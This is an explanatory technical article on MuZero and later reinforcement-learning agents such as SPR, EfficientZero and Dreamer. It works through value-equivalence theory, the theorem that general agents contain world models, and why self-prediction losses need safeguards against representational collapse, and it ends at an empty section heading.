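# Why MuZero's successors added self-prediction and reconstruction losses

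## MuZero and the losses later agents added

MuZero is a reinforcement learning algorithm that the AI lab DeepMind introduced in November 2019. It learns a model of each game from its own play and searches through that model to choose its moves, whereas DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero was given the rules. MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman performance at Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on a standard set of 57 Atari video games.

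Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained MuZero's neural networks to predict only rewards, values and a choice of action. Many later agents have additional tasks, such as predicting their own future internal states or reconstructing the images on the screen. Each task adds a loss, a measure of error that training reduces. Researchers have not settled why the extra losses help, and the answer bears on whether pressure to perform well gives an agent a fuller model of its world than its current rewards require.

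### Learning with and without a model

In reinforcement learning an agent learns from a numerical score. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward. The agent's policy, $\pi$, is the rule by which it chooses actions. The value of a state is the sum of future rewards that the agent can expect from there if it follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, write it as

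$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\Big|\,\pi,\ s_0=s\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies below 1. MuZero's discount in Atari is 0.997, so a point that arrives 1,000 steps from now counts for about a twentieth of a point today. The agent usually cannot see the state itself. It receives an observation, such as an image of the screen, and a single image of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving, so Atari agents take in several recent frames at once.

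Model-free agents learn a policy or value estimates directly from experience. Model-based agents also learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows from an action, and use its predictions to choose actions or to generate extra experience for training. The attraction is sample efficiency, meaning good play from little experience. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh et al., 2019) notes that people learn an Atari game in minutes, while some of the best model-free agents needed tens or hundreds of millions of steps.

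Their own agent, SimPLe, learned to predict the next video frame and then trained inside its predictions. Most of an Atari screen is background, and Kaiser and colleagues found it crucial to stop training on any pixel that the model already predicted well enough. They suspect that fine-tuning large areas of background otherwise drew effort away from small things that decide the game, such as the ball in Pong. Schrittwieser and colleagues had a similar objection to the models of the time. They argued that planning pixel by pixel takes too much computation at scale, and that models which compress the screen but must still be able to rebuild it use most of their capacity on detail that may not matter. In *MuZero*, a later account for general readers, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2020) wrote that knowing an umbrella keeps you dry is more useful than modelling the pattern of the raindrops.

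### How MuZero chooses a move

MuZero consists of three networks. The representation function $h$, which other papers call the encoder, turns the observations so far into a latent state, $s^0=h(o_1,\dots,o_t)$, an array of numbers representing the current situation. In Atari, it compresses the last 32 colour frames and the 32 actions that led to them into 6 × 6 × 256, or 9,216, numbers. The dynamics function $g$ takes a latent state and a candidate action and returns a predicted reward and the next latent state, $r^k,s^k=g(s^{k-1},a^k)$. The prediction function $f$ computes a policy and a value from any latent state, $\mathbf{p}^k,v^k=f(s^k)$. Because $g$ accepts its own output as input, MuZero can apply it repeatedly to look several steps ahead, which is called unrolling the model.

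Before each move MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures one node at a time. The present latent state is the root. Each simulation walks down from the root, and at every node it takes the action with the highest score

$$\text{score}_a=Q_a+C\,P_a\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1+N_a}$$

Here $Q_a$ is the average return that earlier simulations found for action $a$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. $P_a$ is the probability that the policy network gives the action, $N_a$ is the number of times the search has tried it, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total count for all actions at that node, and $C$ starts at about 1.25 and grows slowly with the number of visits. Early on, the policy network guides the search because untried actions have no simulated returns. As the search visits an action more often, the second term shrinks and the choice depends mainly on $Q_a$.

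When a simulation reaches an action that no earlier simulation has tried, the dynamics function computes the reward and the next latent state, and the prediction function computes a policy and a value for that state. The search then adds up the discounted rewards along the path, adds the value at the end, and updates the average value of each action on the way back to the root. MuZero runs 50 simulations per move in Atari and 800 in the board games, then samples its move according to how often the search tried each action at the root. The search uses the real game only at the root, to rule out illegal moves, and relies on the learned networks deeper in the tree.

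### What MuZero trains on

Training replays stored games. The representation function encodes the observations up to some time $t$, and the dynamics function then runs $K=5$ steps forward on the actions that the agent really took, without access to the later screens. At the starting point and after each step, training compares the predictions with targets and adds up the errors:

$$\text{loss}=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\left(E_k^{\text{reward}}+E_k^{\text{value}}+E_k^{\text{policy}}\right)+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

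Each $E_k$ is the error of one prediction after $k$ steps: the reward $r$ against its target $u$, the value $v$ against $z$, or the policy $\mathbf{p}$ against $\pi$, the policy that the search recommends. The weights of all three networks, written $\theta$, are trained together, and the last term only discourages large weights. The targets $u$, $z$ and $\pi$ come from different sources.

| Prediction | Target in Atari | Target in board games |
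|---|---|---|
| Reward $r$ | The reward $u$ that the game returned at that step | None; the term drops out |
| Value $v$ | The next ten real rewards plus the search's own value estimate at the tenth step, all discounted | The final result: −1, 0 or +1 |
| Policy $\mathbf{p}$ | How often the search tried each action in that position | The same |

Only the rewards and the final results come from outside the agent. The policy target, and part of the value target in Atari, come from a search that uses the same networks it is helping to train. Training on the search's output works because the search usually plays better than the policy network alone. It also means that the agent learns mostly from its own estimates in games where points are rare.

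MuZero Reanalyse, a variant for training on less data, reruns the search on stored positions with the latest networks, which gives fresh policy targets for 80% of its training updates.

No term in this loss compares a predicted latent state with one computed from later observations. After $k$ steps, the dynamics function has produced a latent state $s_t^k$ from the observations up to time $t$ and the $k$ actions since. Once the game reaches time $t+k$, the representation function can compute another latent state for the same moment, $s_{t+k}^0$, from the observations up to then. The loss also does not require that the screen can be reconstructed from either state. Schrittwieser and colleagues intended this, so that the latent states could represent the game in any way that gives good predictions of reward, value and policy. A model that gets the values right, whatever else it gets wrong,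 is called value-equivalent. If two situations differ only in the colour of the sky, the loss gives the networks no reason to distinguish them, though they may still do so.

Later agents add a self-prediction loss, a reconstruction loss, or both. A self-prediction loss penalises the distance between the latent state that the model predicts, $s_t^k$, and the one that the encoder computes from the real later observation, $s_{t+k}^0$. A reconstruction loss penalises the error made by an additional network, a decoder, in rebuilding the observation from the latent state.

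### Ten years of play against two hours

Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind trained the original MuZero on 20 billion frames of each Atari game, about ten and a half years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. They trained MuZero Reanalyse on 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days. For the board games, they trained MuZero on a million batches of 2,048 positions, using 1,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate the positions through self-play.

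Much of the work on added losses uses far less data. Kaiser and colleagues tested SimPLe on 26 Atari games with 100,000 agent steps in each, a setting that became the Atari 100k benchmark. Each action lasts four frames, so 100,000 steps make 400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play. That is 1/50,000 of the data used to train the original MuZero and 1/500 of the data used to train Reanalyse. The human testers had about the same amount of time to learn the games before they set the reference scores.

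Points in one game mean nothing in another, so researchers rescale them:

$$\text{human-normalised score}=\frac{\text{agent}-\text{random}}{\text{human}-\text{random}}$$

A normalised score puts random play at 0 and the human reference at 1. *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020) reports that its agent, SPR, averaged 17.1 points on Breakout after 100,000 steps. Random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5, so SPR's normalised score is (17.1 − 1.7) / (30.5 − 1.7), or about 0.53.

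Papers then report the mean and the median over all games, which can differ widely. The original MuZero's mean over 57 games was 4,999% and its median 2,041%. It reached 28,487% on Time Pilot, where the human reference is low, and 0% on Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored no points. A few games like Time Pilot can greatly raise the mean. Schwarzer and colleagues found that only a handful of games usually influence the median, and they call it an unreliable measure of overall performance. A small difference between two agents on either figure is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

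### The order in which the agents appeared

SPR dates from July 2020, eight months after MuZero. It is a model-free agent that adds a self-prediction loss to a version of the earlier Rainbow algorithm. It learns a small dynamics model, but uses it only to compute this loss and so shape the encoder, never to plan. Schwarzer and colleagues ended their paper by saying it was unclear whether models like MuZero's, which learn only from reward and value, could work with little data, and whether a loss like theirs would help.

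EfficientZero addressed both points in November 2021. In *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) started from MuZero Reanalyse, which they found did not perform well on Atari 100k. They added a self-prediction loss, which they call the consistency loss, and reached a mean human-normalized score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%, the first result above the human reference on so little data. They also changed how the agent predicts rewards and how it corrects value targets from old games, so these scores don't isolate the contribution of the added loss. According to their paper, de Vries and colleagues had already tested a similar loss with this kind of agent on two environments with simple, low-dimensional observations and found mixed effects.

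The Dreamer agents have a different origin. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces them to *World Models*, a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber that popularised learning a compressed model of an environment and training a controller inside it. In November 2018, a year before MuZero, Danijar Hafner and colleagues presented PlaNet in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018). PlaNet learns its latent states by reconstructing images. *Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (2020) explains that PlaNet plans quickly because it predicts only latent states and rewards during planning. Hafner and colleagues suggested future work on learning without reconstruction, which they thought might help on tasks with more visual variety.

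*Dream to Control* (December 2019) introduced the first Dreamer one month after MuZero. It replaced PlaNet's planning with an actor network that chooses actions and a critic network that estimates values, both trained on sequences that the world model generates. According to *MuDreamer* (2024), DreamerV2 applied the method to Atari in 2020 and used discrete categories for its latent states. The third version, presented in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, January 2023), used one configuration for more than 150 tasks. It still reconstructs its inputs, also learns to predict its next latent state, and acts without search.

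| First published | Agent | Losses beyond reward, value and policy | Use of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | PlaNet | Reconstruction and latent prediction | Planning over action sequences |
| March 2019 | SimPLe | Prediction of the next video frame | Practice inside the model |
| November 2019 | MuZero | None | Tree search |
| December 2019 | Dreamer | Reconstruction and latent prediction | Practice inside the model |
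| July 2020 | SPR | Self-prediction | Shaping the encoder only |
| 2020 | DreamerV2 | Reconstruction and latent prediction | Practice inside the model |
| November 2021 | EfficientZero | Self-prediction | Tree search |
| January 2023 | DreamerV3 | Reconstruction and latent prediction | Practice inside the model |

EfficientZero is the only one of these agents made by adding to MuZero. Dreamer came later than MuZero but was not built from it, and its line reconstructed images from the start. Researchers can therefore remove EfficientZero's self-prediction loss to see whether its performance falls back towards MuZero's, while in Dreamer they can block the reconstruction signal to see whether rewards and values alone are enough to train the model.

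## Theory: how much of the world a model must represent

MuZero's loss lets its networks ignore anything that does not help them predict reward, value or policy. How much they can safely ignore depends on what the agent will use the model for. A model that only has to evaluate one policy for one reward can be wrong about nearly everything else, but an agent that can reach many different goals must have learned something close to the true rules of its environment. Researchers have proved versions of both claims, though the results depend heavily on their assumptions.

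### A position and a light

An agent stands at position 0 or position 1, beside a light that alternates between red and green at every step, so there are four states. At each step the agent can go to 0 or go to 1, staying put if it is already there, and its actions don't affect the light. It earns a reward of 1 for each step that it begins at position 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. If it always goes to 1, its discounted return from position 1 is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. From position 0, it earns nothing on the first step and is at position 1 from then on, so its return is 0.9 × 10 = 9.

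Suppose the agent's model gets the positions right but never changes the color of the light. The model still gives 10 at position 1 and 9 at position 0, and an agent that planned with it would play perfectly.

Now suppose the reward is 1 for each step that begins with a green light, wherever the agent stands. The light is green on every other step, so the true value is 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.26, when the light is green and 0.9 times that, about 4.74, when it is red. The frozen model is the same as before, but its values are now badly wrong, at 10 for green and 0 for red, because its light never changes color.

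### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this dependence on use into a definition. It rests on the Bellman update, the basic step of value-based planning. Take any function $v$ that assigns a number to each state, as a guess at how good the states are. The update for a policy $\pi$ looks one step ahead and adds the reward to the discounted guess for the next state:

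$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

Here $s$ is a real state of the environment, $A$ is the action that the policy chooses there, and $S'$ is the state that follows. Repeating the update many times turns any starting guess into the true value of the policy. A model has rewards and transitions of its own, so it has its own update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. Choose a set $\Pi$ of policies and a set $\mathcal{V}$ of such functions. The model is value-equivalent to the environment for that choice if the two updates always agree:

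$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v=\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v\quad\text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\text{ and all }v\in\mathcal{V}$$

In the example with the reward for position 1, let $\Pi$ contain only the policy "always go to 1", and let $\mathcal{V}$ contain only the function that gives 10 at position 1 and 9 at position 0. The true update and the frozen model's update both give 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 at position 1 and 0.9 × 10 = 9 at position 0, so the frozen model qualifies. It no longer qualifies if we add to $\mathcal{V}$ a function that is 1 when the light is green and 0 when it is red. At position 1 with a red light, the true update is 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, because the light is about to turn green, but the frozen model gives 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1.

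The class of qualifying models can only shrink in this way. Each new policy or function brings more equations for a model to satisfy, and a model that has already failed one equation cannot return. The true model satisfies them all, so it always stays in the class. Grimm and colleagues also bounded the speed at which the class shrinks. With known rewards, $|\mathcal{S}|$ states, $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, $m$ independent policies and $k$ independent functions, the number of dimensions along which a qualifying model can still vary is at most

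$$|\mathcal{S}|\left(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}|-mk\right)$$

A full table of the light world's transitions has 24 free numbers: four states, two actions, and three independent probabilities for each pair. With one policy and four functions, the bound on how many stay free is 16, because a single policy gives no information about the actions it never takes. With two policies and three functions, the bound is 8. With two policies ("always go to 0" and "always go to 1") and four functions, it is zero, and only the true model is left. Adding a function that is a weighted sum of those already in the set changes nothing. Determining an entire model this way takes about as many independent functions as the environment has states, which is infeasible for a game like Go.

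Grimm and colleagues saw an advantage in letting a model leave out details that don't affect value. The usual way to fit a model is to maximize the probability it assigns to the observed transitions, whether or not they matter for reward. They proved that when the available networks are too small to represent the whole environment, this method can choose a model that gives wrong values even though the same networks could represent a value-equivalent one. For example, if a model has room for either an agent's position or the state of a light, and reward depends only on position, it should leave out the light. This is the main theoretical argument for MuZero's design, and it counts against a loss that makes the model account for every detail on the screen.

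### Proper value equivalence

Requiring agreement for every function is more than planning needs, since most functions are not the value of any policy. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, therefore dropped the set of functions. A model is proper value-equivalent for a set of policies if it gives each of them its correct value:

$$\mathcal{M}^{\infty}(\Pi)=\left\{\tilde m:\ \tilde v_\pi=v_\pi\ \text{for all }\pi\in\Pi\right\}$$

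In this formula $\tilde v_\pi$ is the value of policy $\pi$ in the model $\tilde m$, and $v_\pi$ is its value in the environment.

Many models can meet this condition even when $\Pi$ contains every possible policy. For example, if the reward is for a green light that the agent cannot influence, every policy has value 5.26 when the light is green and 4.74 when it is red. A model may then freeze the agent's position, scramble it or swap the two actions and still get every value right. The function that is 1 at position 1 and 0 at position 0 would expose the error, but proper value equivalence never tests it because no policy has that value function under this reward. Grimm and colleagues proved that, in general, if the values of all the policies in $\Pi$ depend on only part of the state, a model can give the rest of the state any dynamics and still meet the condition.

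The model could even predict that the light never changes and still get every value right, provided that its predicted rewards were wrong in a way that compensated. With a reward of 0.526 for green and 0.474 for red at every step, a permanently green light is worth 5.26 and a permanently red one 4.74, which are the correct values. MuZero's loss rules out this particular model because it compares predicted rewards with real ones.

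What a model must represent depends on the policies it has to evaluate as much as on the reward. Suppose the reward is for being at position 1, and the agent goes to 1 when it sees green and to 0 when it sees red. Starting at position 1 with a green light, this policy has a true value of about 5.74, because the agent leaves position 1 whenever the light turns red. The frozen model values it at 10, because its light stays green. The frozen light is therefore harmless only for policies that don't depend on the light. A model that must be right about every policy has to predict the light correctly, even though the reward doesn't depend on it.

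Grimm and colleagues proved that if a model is proper value-equivalent for all deterministic policies, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. They also argued that no larger class of models can carry this guarantee without further information, because any policy left out might be the only optimal one. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a model outside the class can still lead to perfect play, as the frozen light does when the reward is for position. In a small gridworld called Four Rooms, they sampled one qualifying model and found that it allowed many diagonal moves that the real environment forbids, but the errors balanced out and every policy kept its correct value.

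### What MuZero's loss guarantees

Grimm and colleagues then connected the definition to a simplified MuZero. They replaced its loss with plain squared errors on reward and value, left out the policy term, and treated the search's value estimate as the value network's own output. They also assumed that the network's value errors are not concentrated in a few rarely visited states. For the agent's current policy $\pi$, with the model unrolled $K$ steps, they proved that

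$$C\cdot\mathbb{E}\left[\text{loss}\right]\ \ge\ \left\lVert v_\pi-\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi^{K}v_\pi\right\rVert^{2}$$

The right-hand side measures how far the policy's true value shifts after $K$ Bellman updates in the model. It is zero when the model gives the policy its correct value. The proof uses the value error before any unrolling to bound the value network's error, then uses the errors after unrolling to bound the model's error. If training brings the loss to zero, the model must be proper value-equivalent for $\pi$.

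The inequality gives a much weaker guarantee when the loss is small but not zero. With MuZero's Atari settings, $C$ is at least about 4,700, so an average loss of 0.01 would allow a typical value error of nearly 7.

A more serious limit is that the result holds only for the policy the agent currently follows. MuZero searches its model to find a better policy, and the guarantee about planning requires correct values for all deterministic policies. He et al. found that MuZero's model evaluates unfamiliar policies poorly. Grimm et al. tried to cover more policies by storing past versions of the agent's policy and adding a value loss for each. On 57 Atari games, with 500 million frames per game, this raised the median human-normalised score by what they call a small but significant amount. They trained their version of MuZero without replaying old games, and they note that replay may bring some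 of the same benefit.

### When the environment is random

The proof contains an inequality that conceals a further difficulty. Let $V$ be the value target that training computes from what really happened, and $\hat v$ the value that the model predicted. If the outcome is random, and the model makes random predictions of its own, the expected squared error splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(V-\hat v)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[V]-\mathbb{E}[\hat v]\right)^2+\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)$$

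Only the first part of the sum measures whether the model is right on average. Grimm and colleagues could drop the variances because they needed only a lower bound on the loss, but training minimises the whole sum.

Suppose a coin toss now decides the light's colour at each step, and the reward is for green. Green is then worth 5.5 and red 4.5. A model that always predicts a single blended state worth 5 has an expected squared error of 0.25. A model that tosses its own fair coin, as the environment does, predicts 5.5 or 4.5. It is exactly right half the time and off by 1 the other half, so its expected squared error is 0.5. The blended model therefore has a lower expected loss than a perfect copy of the environment, and more data will not correct this.

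The bias depends on how a method computes its loss. Value-aware model learning (VAML), an older family of methods, also trains a model by its effect on values. According to Grimm and colleagues, VAML minimises the worst mismatch between the model's Bellman updates and the environment's over a family of possible value functions, while its successor IterVAML uses only the current value estimate. A Bellman update averages over next states before any squaring. A loss that averages the model's predictions first therefore has no $\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)$ term and does not penalise the fair coin.

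MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so $\operatorname{Var}(\hat v)$ is zero and the function can only predict a blended state. This gives the correct average for a fixed policy. It fails when the best action depends on which colour comes up, because the search has one predicted state for both colours and cannot plan a separate response to each. He et al. point out that MuZero was designed for deterministic environments. Go and chess are deterministic, so the bias cannot explain why an added loss would help there.

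The algebra also does not show that training on values is unstable. Training on a biased loss can converge smoothly to the wrong model, without the oscillation or divergence of unstable training. A more plausible reason to expect instability is that the model learns to match value estimates that keep changing as the agent improves. This reason applies in deterministic environments too, but it does not establish that instability occurs, which has to be tested by experiment.

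### Agents that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (listed in the ICML proceedings as *General agents need world models*), Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what the choices of an agent that performs well reveal about its environment. They assumed that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed rules, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and receives a goal instead of a reward. The goal and the history so far fully determine its choices.

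A simple goal is to be in one of a set of states now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can follow one another in a sequence, and the word "or" can join several sequences into one larger goal. The depth of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth $n$, in the sense that its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best achievable chance. The number $\delta$ is its failure rate. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can query such an agent can recover an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$ in the environment, with an error of at most

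$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 50 lets us estimate the probability to within 0.11. At depth 1,000, the error bound falls to 0.024. The relative error can be larger for rare events. If the true probability is 0.01, the bound at depth 50 is 0.021, larger than the probability, so the agent need not have learned that the event can happen.

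The method offers the agent bets and infers the probability from its choices. Suppose the light changes colour with probability 0.7, and we want to recover that number. We give the agent a goal involving ten trials, in each of which it must reach position 0 while the light is red and stay there for a step. The agent can meet the goal by going to 0 first and having the light turn green in at most $r$ trials, or by going to 1 first and having it turn green in more than $r$. Its first action shows which bet it has taken. At $r=6$, the bet on "more than six" wins with probability 0.65, so a good agent takes it. At $r=7$, the bet on "at most seven" wins with probability 0.62, so the agent switches. The switch shows that the median number of changes is seven in ten, which gives an estimate of 0.7. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which adds to the error.

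The original light always changes. An agent that modeled it as frozen would bet that green never follows red and lose every time. That is a failure rate of 1, and the theorem covers only agents with a lower rate, so every agent it covers must represent that the light changes.

The theorem does not cover every capable agent. Richens and colleagues showed that no general procedure can recover the transition probabilities from the policy of an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach on the next step. Such an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work. An agent like MuZero, which pursues one fixed reward in each game, also falls outside the assumptions, because nobody can give it other goals and watch how its choices change.

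For the agents the theorem covers, the policy contains enough information to rebuild the environment's transitions. Richens and colleagues conclude that no model-free path leads to general agents. They add that the theorem does not show that an agent uses this information to plan, and none of the agent's networks has to predict a next state. So the theorem does not show that an agent needs a self-prediction or reconstruction loss to become general.

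They tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, on agents trained on varying amounts of random experience. Agents with more experience handled deeper goals, and the models recovered from them were more accurate. At every depth the agents failed completely on some goals and so did not meet the theorem's condition, but the average error still fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. In this small environment, a low average failure rate was enough for the method to work.

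### Replies to the theorem

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem, proving a similar bound for agents that choose at random and for agents that see only part of the state, provided that the failure rate is below one half. It also shows that far fewer goals suffice, since the proof needs only those that join two sequences.

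The extension holds even for an agent that sees the same thing in every state. Cifuentes explains that such an agent can satisfy the goals by moving at random until it has visited the right states often enough, and that it only needs to work out the arithmetic behind its opening bet. It may never know that it has reached a goal, because the goals refer to hidden states. He notes that if the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world, and that a penalty for taking time might make the result false. This suggests that part of the theorem's strength comes from its unusual goals, which directly test knowledge of individual probabilities and allow unlimited time.

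Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, objected to the demand for competence at every goal. They proved that if a suboptimal agent chooses actions using only the current state and the goal, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some deeper goal at which it fails more often. This shows that uniform competence is a demanding requirement, but does not rule it out for all imperfect agents. The agents in the proof cannot remember their progress through a long sequence of goals, whereas Richens and colleagues allowed for memory.

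Lu and colleagues require competence only at goals that depend on one particular transition, and obtain a tighter bound for that transition. With a failure rate of 0.1, a depth of 50 and a true probability of one half, their bound is about 0.04, compared with 0.11 in the original theorem. Their procedure needs the true probability as an input, because it checks whether the agent's behaviour is consistent with that probability. On their account, a good agent may correctly model the transitions its success depends on and be wrong about much of the rest.

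### How much each demand forces into a model

The results differ mainly in how many questions a model or an agent must answer correctly. The table applies them to the original light world, where the light changes at every step. The reward is for position 1 unless stated otherwise.

| What must be right | What this forces | Can the light be frozen? |
|---|---|---|
| The value of one policy that ignores the light | Only what affects that value | Yes |
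| The value of the same policy under both rewards | The position and the light | No: for green the model gives 10 and 0 |
| The value of every policy | Whatever can change the value of any policy | No: some policies react to the light |
| The Bellman update for every policy and every function | The exact environment | No |
| Success at all goals up to a large depth | All but rare transitions, approximately | No |

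A model has to represent the least when it must predict only a single reward, and it has to represent more as the set of policies it must be accurate for grows. Under the reward for green, though, the model can ignore position even if it must be accurate for every policy. Only a change of reward or a wider range of goals would force it to represent position. Training on one reward doesn't require this, and the agent's search examines only a limited range of policies. Whatever else its model represents must come from the way the networks learn or from an additional loss.

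### Learning from limited data

These theorems all concern models that already give the right values or agents that already perform well. They do not cover how a network learns to do this, or how much experience it needs. Value equivalence defines which models are good enough, and usually many are, but two networks with the same training loss may differ in how close they are to the set of such models.

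In the light world, a task loss can teach the agent very little early on. Suppose that the reward is for position 1 and that the agent never leaves position 0 in its first 100 steps. Every reward and value target is then zero, so a network that maps all four states to the same latent state and always predicts zero fits them perfectly. That network is far from value-equivalent, because position 1 is worth 10. The agent also saw the light change 100 times in those steps, but MuZero's loss did not use those changes. Ye and colleagues gave a similar diagnosis for EfficientZero, that training signals are too weak when data is scarce.

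With enough capacity and data, proper value equivalence gives no reason to expect that modelling details that don't affect value, such as the light, will improve the policy. A small network may do worse if it tries to model them. With little data, an added loss that draws on every observation may help the network learn a usable representation sooner, even if the agent never needs some of what the network learns. The theorems don't predict how large either effect will be.

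## Theory: what self-prediction and reconstruction teach a network

Self-prediction and reconstruction losses both let a network learn from steps that bring no reward, such as those an agent spends at position 0 in the light world. They compare its predictions with different targets, so they allow it to leave out different information.

### The two losses in one notation

Write $\phi$ for the encoder, $z_t=\phi(o_t)$ for the latent state of the observation $o_t$, $g$ for the dynamics function and $d$ for the decoder. For a single step with action $a_t$, the losses are

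$$L_{\text{self}}=\left\lVert g(z_t,a_t)-\phi(o_{t+1})\right\rVert^2\qquad L_{\text{rec}}=\left\lVert d\big(g(z_t,a_t)\big)-o_{t+1}\right\rVert^2$$

This version of the reconstruction loss rebuilds the next observation and is close to the one that *When does Self-Prediction help* (Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues, 2024) analysed. Dreamer's decoder instead rebuilds the current observation, and a separate loss trains the latent prediction.

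Training cannot change the target of the reconstruction loss, because the environment supplies $o_{t+1}$, but it can change the target of the self-prediction loss, which is an output of the encoder.

### Collapse and its remedies

If the encoder maps every observation to the same vector $c$ and the dynamics function returns $c$ for every action, the self-prediction loss is zero but the latent state contains no information. This failure is called collapse. It can also be partial, with latent states that differ only along a few of their many dimensions. Reconstruction does not have this problem, because a decoder that always receives $c$ can produce only one image, which cannot match observations that differ.

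An encoder can also lower the loss by shrinking its latent states, without making them constant. If it halves every latent state and the dynamics function adjusts to match, the squared error falls to a quarter of its previous value, but the predictions are no more useful.

Reward and value losses work against collapse, since a constant latent state cannot predict a reward that varies. But they don't prevent it while every reward is zero, which is when an agent most needs another signal. Designers therefore build safeguards against collapse into the self-prediction loss.

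The most common safeguard against collapse is the stop-gradient. Training treats $\phi(o_{t+1})$ as a fixed target and updates only the prediction side, so the encoder cannot lower the loss by moving the target towards the prediction. The constant solution still has zero loss, but gradient updates no longer push the targets directly towards it.

Many agents also compute the target with a second encoder, whose weights $\bar\phi$ move slightly towards the current weights $\phi$ after each update, $\bar\phi\leftarrow\tau\bar\phi+(1-\tau)\phi$. With $\tau=0.99$, the target encoder would close about 63% of the gap in 100 updates if the current weights stayed fixed. SPR uses such a slow target, while EfficientZero uses the current encoder with a stop-gradient.

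A third remedy is to train the predictor faster than the encoder, so that it stays close to the best predictor for the current latent states. *Dreamer-CDP* (Hauri and Zenke, 2026) does this in a version of DreamerV3 without reconstruction by giving the predictors a higher learning rate. It keeps the stop-gradient but uses no slow target.

SPR and EfficientZero also normalise the error by comparing only the directions of the two vectors, so the network cannot reduce the error by shrinking them. Normalising alone cannot prevent collapse, though, because the directions still match if the network outputs the same vector for every state.

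The stop-gradient also helps when the environment is random. Suppose a coin toss decides the colour of the light, and the encoder represents green as 1 and red as 0. The best prediction is 0.5, with an expected squared error of 0.25. Without a stop-gradient, the encoder can cut that error to 0.0625 by representing the colours as 0.75 and 0.25 instead. In *Bridging State and History Representations*, Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024) proved that with the stop-gradient, training can settle only where the latent state correctly predicts the average next latent state. They found no such guarantee without it.

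### Why training does not collapse

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2022) explains, for a simplified case, why a network with a stop-gradient should learn anything useful. The environment has finitely many states, the policy is fixed, and the encoder is a table $\Phi$ with one row for each state and $k$ columns, so each state has a latent of $k$ numbers. The predictor is a $k\times k$ matrix $P$, which is always the best possible predictor for the current table. The table changes continuously by following the gradient with the target held fixed.

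Under these conditions, $\Phi^{\top}\Phi$ never changes. This matrix contains the lengths of the columns and the angles between them, so columns that start out different cannot merge and none can shrink to zero. The proof takes two steps. Write $E$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the product $\Phi P$. Because $P$ is already optimal, no change to it can reduce the loss, which means $\Phi^{\top}E=0$. The table moves at the rate $\dot\Phi=-EP^{\top}$, so

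$$\Phi^{\top}\dot\Phi=-\left(\Phi^{\top}E\right)P^{\top}=0$$

Every column therefore moves at right angles to all the columns, and the table rotates without shrinking.

Suppose a light is either green or red and keeps its colour with probability 0.9 at each step. Its latent is one number, which starts at 1 for green and 0 for red. The best predictor multiplies the latent by 0.9. After green it predicts 0.9, which is the correct average. After red it predicts 0, but the average next latent is 0.1. If the target is held fixed, gradient descent leaves the green latent unchanged and raises the red one at a rate of 0.09, so the vector of the two latents, (1, 0), turns without changing length. If the gradient also flows through the target, the green latent falls at a rate of 0.19 while the red one rises at 0.18, and the vector shrinks.

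With the stop-gradient, the rotation ends at (0.707, 0.707), where green and red have the same latent. The column has kept its length, as the theorem guarantees, but the single-number latent is now useless. A constant is the easiest thing to predict, and nothing prevents a single column from becoming constant. If a second column starts at right angles to the first, it stays at right angles, so when the first becomes constant, the second must give green and red different values. The theorem's protection therefore only matters for latent states with at least two numbers.

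Tang and colleagues checked the result on 100 randomly generated environments, using representations with two columns. The columns began to align when the researchers removed the stop-gradient, and also when they kept it but added noise to the optimal predictor. With finite learning rates, the representations partially collapsed even in the full method.

### What the surviving features represent

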